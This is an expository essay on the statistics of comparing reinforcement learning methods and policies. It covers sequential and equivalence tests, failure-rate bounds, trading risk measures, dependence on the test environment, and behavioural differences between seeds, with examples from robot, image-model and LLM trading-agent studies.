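A team may prefer to start with a few runs and add more only if the result is unclear. Doing this with an ordinary test raises the error rate, because each check of the data is another chance to draw a wrong conclusion. Checking a 0.05-level test at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result gives a false positive about 14% of the time. Stopping as soon as TOST succeeds can also increase false claims of equivalence. Sequential tests avoid this by controlling the error rate across all the checks.

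The test in *Beyond Binary Success*, for scores between 0 and 1, uses a running total that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies the total by 1 + ξ*D*, where *D* is the new policy's score minus the old one's. The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the total responds to *D*, and the evaluator may adjust it using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the total reaches 20.

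This test cannot show equivalence. In one of its applications, policies trained with SAC and TD3 balanced a simulated pendulum perfectly in every trial, and the test found no difference after 1,000 trials of each. A small change to the rule would have allowed the evaluator to conclude equivalence. After each trial, the evaluator would multiply one total by 1 + ξ(δ − *D*) and another by 1 + ξ(δ + *D*), and would conclude equivalence once both had reached 20. As in TOST, each total is used to test for a relevant difference in one direction. Because the pendulum scores were all equal, *D* was always zero, so with a margin of 0.05 and ξ = 1, both totals would have grown by 5% per trial and passed 20 after 62 trials. Koobs and Koning develop sequential equivalence tests from e-values, while Knopov and Shvai leave sequential designs to future work.

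Sequential tests save the most trials when policies differ clearly. When Snyder and colleagues compared two towel-folding policies with success rates of 56% and 92%, their test needed only about 20 of the 50 trials per policy. Two closer comparisons, 59% against 68% and 68% against 76%, remained undecided after 100 trials. The team estimated that reaching a decision would take about 500 trials if those were the true rates, and warned against accepting the null hypothesis. The "AcceptNull" outcome in their procedure means that the new policy is worse, not that the two are equal.

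These robot tests compare finished policies, so they do not reduce the number of policies a team must train to compare methods. Mathieu and colleagues' test, AdaStop, compares training runs instead. It adds a few runs per method at a time, compares the scores with a permutation test and divides the permitted error among the rounds. On the released SAC and TD3 scores, it reached 82% power with an average of about 12 runs per method, whereas the fixed-size tests needed 15 to reach 80%.

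However, when AdaStop reaches the end of its budget, it makes the familiar error of accepting equality for every pair of methods it has not found to differ. On a simulated hopping robot, its result after 30 runs each was that SAC and PPO "perform equally". The procedure has no equivalence margin, and an ordinary t-test with 30 runs per method would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. Elsewhere in the same paper, Mathieu and colleagues more accurately describe the outcome as a failure to decide which method is better within the budget.

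### Leaving the question open

A team that reports a comparison as undecided can still report what it did learn. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential testing to rankings of several robot policies, and its method returns a partial ranking when the data do not support a complete one. The method runs more trials on policies that are hard to separate and limits the probability of any error in the ranking (to 10% in the main experiments). It used up to 50% fewer trials than other methods with the same guarantee.

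On seven policies from RoboArena, a public benchmark, AnyRank identified the two weakest after 5,106 trials but left the other five unordered, whose average progress scores ranged only from 40% to 46%. Four versions of a popular ranking model without AnyRank's error control ranked all seven policies from the same evaluations, but produced three different orders.

Non-significance is not transitive, so the policies in an unordered group cannot be treated as equal. In a smaller comparison with 1,200 trials, AnyRank ranked the policy π₀-FAST above π₀ but could not separate a third policy, PG-Diff, from either.

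If the result for the image model were inconclusive, the report would give the interval, the margin and the number of runs a conclusive test might take (12 to 42 per method). Another group could then judge whether to train that many.

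## If average performance is equivalent, are the policies interchangeable?

Suppose Knopov and Shvai had trained the 12 to 42 runs per method that their image-model comparison might have needed, and TOST had shown equivalence within 0.01. A user could then switch between the training methods and expect about the same average score, but the methods could still differ in ways that the average doesn't measure.

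### Differences between tasks

The score in that comparison is itself an average over five test sets. Each contains a different kind of unfamiliar image, which the model has to separate from familiar ones. The four runs that Knopov and Shvai analyzed had these means:

| Test set | Standard method | Newer method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.587 | 0.614 | +0.028 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.632 | 0.640 | +0.008 |
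| DTD (textures) | 0.730 | 0.746 | +0.016 |
| LSUN-R (scenes) | 0.775 | 0.762 | −0.012 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.788 | 0.776 | −0.012 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.708 | +0.006 |

The average difference is within the margin of 0.01, but four of the five separate differences exceed it, two in each direction. None of them is precise, since the standard method's own two runs differ by 0.038 on house numbers. More runs would give better estimates, but a gain on house numbers would still cancel a loss on scenes in a test on the average. A model used mostly on unfamiliar scenes could therefore perform worse under one policy even if the two were equivalent on average.

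To claim equivalence on all five test sets, a researcher has to test each one. The combined claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because every test must succeed, but it needs more runs. If the methods are equal and the tests are independent with 80% power each, all five succeed only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 96% power per test, and therefore about 57% more runs, even if scores on a single test set vary no more than the average across test sets does.

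### Rare failing runs

Small experiments often miss rare failures, and TOST does not protect against this. If method A's runs all score about 80 with a standard deviation of 1, and method B's do the same except that 5% of them score zero, the true means differ by 4 points. With ten runs per method and a margin of 3 points, TOST would wrongly find equivalence in about 60% of experiments, rather than the intended maximum of 5%.

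With enough runs, the lower mean would become apparent. But if method B's successful runs scored 84.2, both true means would be 80, and it would be correct to conclude that average performance is equivalent even though method B occasionally produces a useless policy. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend estimating the frequency of failure separately.

If a method fails with probability *p*, all *n* runs succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no run has failed:

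$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten successful runs are thus compatible with a method that fails a quarter of the time. Bounding the failure rate at 5% takes 59 runs if none fail and 93 if one does. Comparing failure rates takes even more runs. If two methods both fail in 5% of runs, a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 percentage points needs roughly 235 runs per method for 80% power. For one finished policy, the same bounds apply to evaluation episodes, which usually take much less compute than training runs.

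Frequent failures are easier to find, as long as researchers look at the individual scores. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* plots the final return of all 50 seeds for each variant. In a simulated gene-therapy task, one variant had a dense cluster of low returns and a wide spread of higher ones. For 16 of its 50 seeds, the policy completed the required sequence at most 15% of the time.

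### Spread, worst cases and drawdowns

Policies that never fail outright can still differ in how predictable they are. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) point out that infinitely many distributions of returns share the same mean. They propose also measuring how much a fixed policy's return varies between episodes.

In trading, policies with the same mean and standard deviation can still differ in a way that matters to investors. The table shows three invented policies over one year in which cash earns nothing.

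| Policy | Monthly returns | Annual Sharpe ratio | Worst month | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% and −2% in alternate months | 1.1 | −2% | 2% |
| B | −2% for six months, then +4% for six | 1.1 | −2% | 11.4% |
| C | +1.9% in eleven months, −8.9% in one | 1.1 | −8.9% | 8.9% |

All three policies average 1% a month, with a standard deviation of 3.1%, and end the year up about 12.1%. But their maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, ranges from 2% to 11.4%. An investor who sells after losing 10% would abandon policy B just before it recovers. Policy C would look almost riskless in a test period that happened to miss its bad month.

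The Calmar ratio divides the annual return by the maximum drawdown, which gives about 6.0 for policy A, 1.1 for B and 1.4 for C. Another common measure, expected shortfall, averages the worst returns, such as the lowest 5%. In a test of 91 trading days, it would use only four or five days. Maximum drawdowns tend to grow with the length of the test, so a fair comparison uses the same period for every policy.

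Policies can rank differently on these measures. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) trained several trading methods on five seeds each and tested them on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Its own method had the highest average total return of the reinforcement learning methods, but a version of SAC had a better average Sharpe ratio, Calmar ratio and drawdown.

A small share of trades can also cause most of the losses. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examined 6,400 closed positions on their laboratory's platform, where language models trade mostly with simulated money. Only 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, a forced closure after heavy losses on a leveraged position, but these accounted for 74% of gross losses. One combination of strategy and trading frequency made up about 11% of the positions and 62% of the liquidations. Comparing typical trades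 would miss most of this risk.

When comparing training methods, the spread between runs matters too, but it takes many runs to show that two methods have a similar spread. If scores are normally distributed and the true standard deviations are equal, it takes about 170 runs per method to show with 80% power that the standard deviations are within a factor of 1.25 of each other.

### Dependence on the test environment

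Two policies can also perform equally in one environment and differently in another. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested 12 trading policies on the same simulated price paths while changing how the simulator executed their orders. Five policies used signals from language models, and seven followed conventional rules such as buying and holding. In the near-ideal setting, the simulator filled every order immediately and in full. In the default setting, orders waited one time step, larger trades moved the price, and orders could go partly or entirely unfilled.

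In a volatile market with two assets, 26 of the 66 pairs of policies changed order between the default and near-ideal settings. Buy-and-hold and a policy based on DeepSeek had almost the same Sharpe ratio in the default setting (9.46 and 9.51), but their ratios in the near-ideal setting were 10.95 and 8.19. The ratios are unusually high because each run had only 12 steps. Someone who tested only the default setting might have concluded that the two policies were interchangeable.

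The evidence for such a large reshuffling is limited. Xue used ten price paths, and the policies' confidence intervals overlap considerably. Kendall's tau between the rankings in the two settings (1 means identical rankings) was 0.21 in the volatile market and 0.82 in a calm one. It was 0.85 in a similar volatile-market test with ten assets, and ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across execution settings for the seven conventional policies on real prices. Ranking by total return instead of Sharpe ratio also gave a more stable order, partly because the Sharpe ratio uses a standard deviation, which is noisy when estimated from 12 returns.

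As with a shared test set or a single price history, adding seeds would not reveal that the result depends on the environment. In environment *e*, the expected difference between methods A and B is

$$\Delta(e) = \Delta + d_A(e) - d_B(e)$$

where Δ is their average difference across all relevant environments, and the *d* terms are the amounts by which this environment helps or hurts each method. Every run in the environment includes the same *d* terms, so if method A is 5 points better on average but this environment favors method B by 5 points, an unlimited number of seeds would show no difference at all.

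Testing in more environments gives a more precise estimate of the overall difference. If one method's advantage varies across environments with a standard deviation of 5 points, an estimate from one environment has a standard error of at least 5 points. Averaging over four independently chosen environments reduces that minimum to 2.5 points. For trading, Xue recommends rerunning the whole comparison with at least one other plausible set of execution rules. Adjusting the original scores would not be enough, because the share of a policy's orders that were filled and its trading costs explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking.

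Robot policies trained with the same method can also respond differently to a new environment. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies learned to reorient a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but often failed on a real robot, where it required precise timing. The researchers therefore trained policies from several random seeds, tested each in simulation with random noise added to its actions, and kept the one with the highest success rate. Success under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot.

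### Equal scores and equal actions

Two classifiers that are each right in 90% of cases can disagree on up to 20% of them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reviews research on such disagreements, which can make decisions about individuals arbitrary. Policies can differ even more, because each action affects which situations the agent faces next.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how differently a method's policies behave when the training seed changes:

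$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\left[D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

*D* measures how much the action probabilities of two policies π and π′ differ in a state *s*, and is zero if they are identical. The formula averages *D* over pairs of independently trained policies and over μ, the distribution of states that such policies visit.

Hussing and colleagues modified two algorithms to keep actions more random where a policy's two estimates of future reward disagreed. On 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, this reduced the divergence between policies about a hundredfold, with comparable average returns. They did not test whether the returns were equivalent, and the strongest settings lowered them by about 5% for one algorithm and more than 10% for the other. More random actions also make probability distributions overlap more, which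 could explain part of the drop in divergence. But the distance between the policies' actions also fell in the one algorithm for which they measured it.

The differences were visible in how a simulated cheetah started moving. Of three policies from ordinary training, one started with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. With the modification, all three started with a wide jump.

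Different actions don't always lead to different results. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three language models, which fell short of the best achievable result by almost the same average amount (2.63% to 2.64%). When the researchers required a trade and repeated each situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations and two Qwen3.7 models changed theirs in about 90–95%. These changes did not measurably worsen the results. However, the models' choices were no better than chance, so they would probably have scored about the same whatever they chose. The study also found only that the models' averages did not differ significantly, and it set no equivalence margin.

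Differences in behavior matter more when a policy is part of a larger system. Suppose a firm divides its money equally between two trading policies that are equally volatile and each have a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. If their returns are uncorrelated, the combined Sharpe ratio is 1.41. Replacing one with a policy that has the same volatility and Sharpe ratio but a correlation of 0.9 with the other would lower the combined ratio to 1.03.

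When actions are discrete, researchers can measure the share of states in which two policies choose the same action. This share needs a baseline, because two policies that each go left 90% of the time, regardless of the state, would agree in 82% of states by chance. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) compared two policies for balancing a pole on a cart, using 5,000 states visited by each. The policies agreed in 51.38% of states. Always guessing each policy's more common action in the states it visited would have been right 51.32% of the time. The two policies had very different scores (500 and 131), so this result is weak evidence of how often equally good policies agree.

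Policies that usually choose the same actions can still perform poorly. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), rounding the estimated values of actions made policies from different seeds agree more often on two Atari games, but on Breakout they often agreed on the wrong actions. Adding regularization, which discourages extreme network weights, raised returns and preserved the agreement. The paper concludes that performance did not suffer, based on returns "within variance of the baseline", but it does not test for equivalence.

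In small environments with known rules, researchers can check exactly whether two policies behave identically. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes a method that starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. If two policies produce the same states and transition probabilities, no test in that environment can distinguish them.

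Gross and colleagues found such policies among networks trained from different seeds to imitate the same expert, although the networks relied on different features of the state. When the environment changed, combining several of these policies could work better than using one alone. This is only possible if policies that had behaved identically in the original environment chose different actions in the new one.
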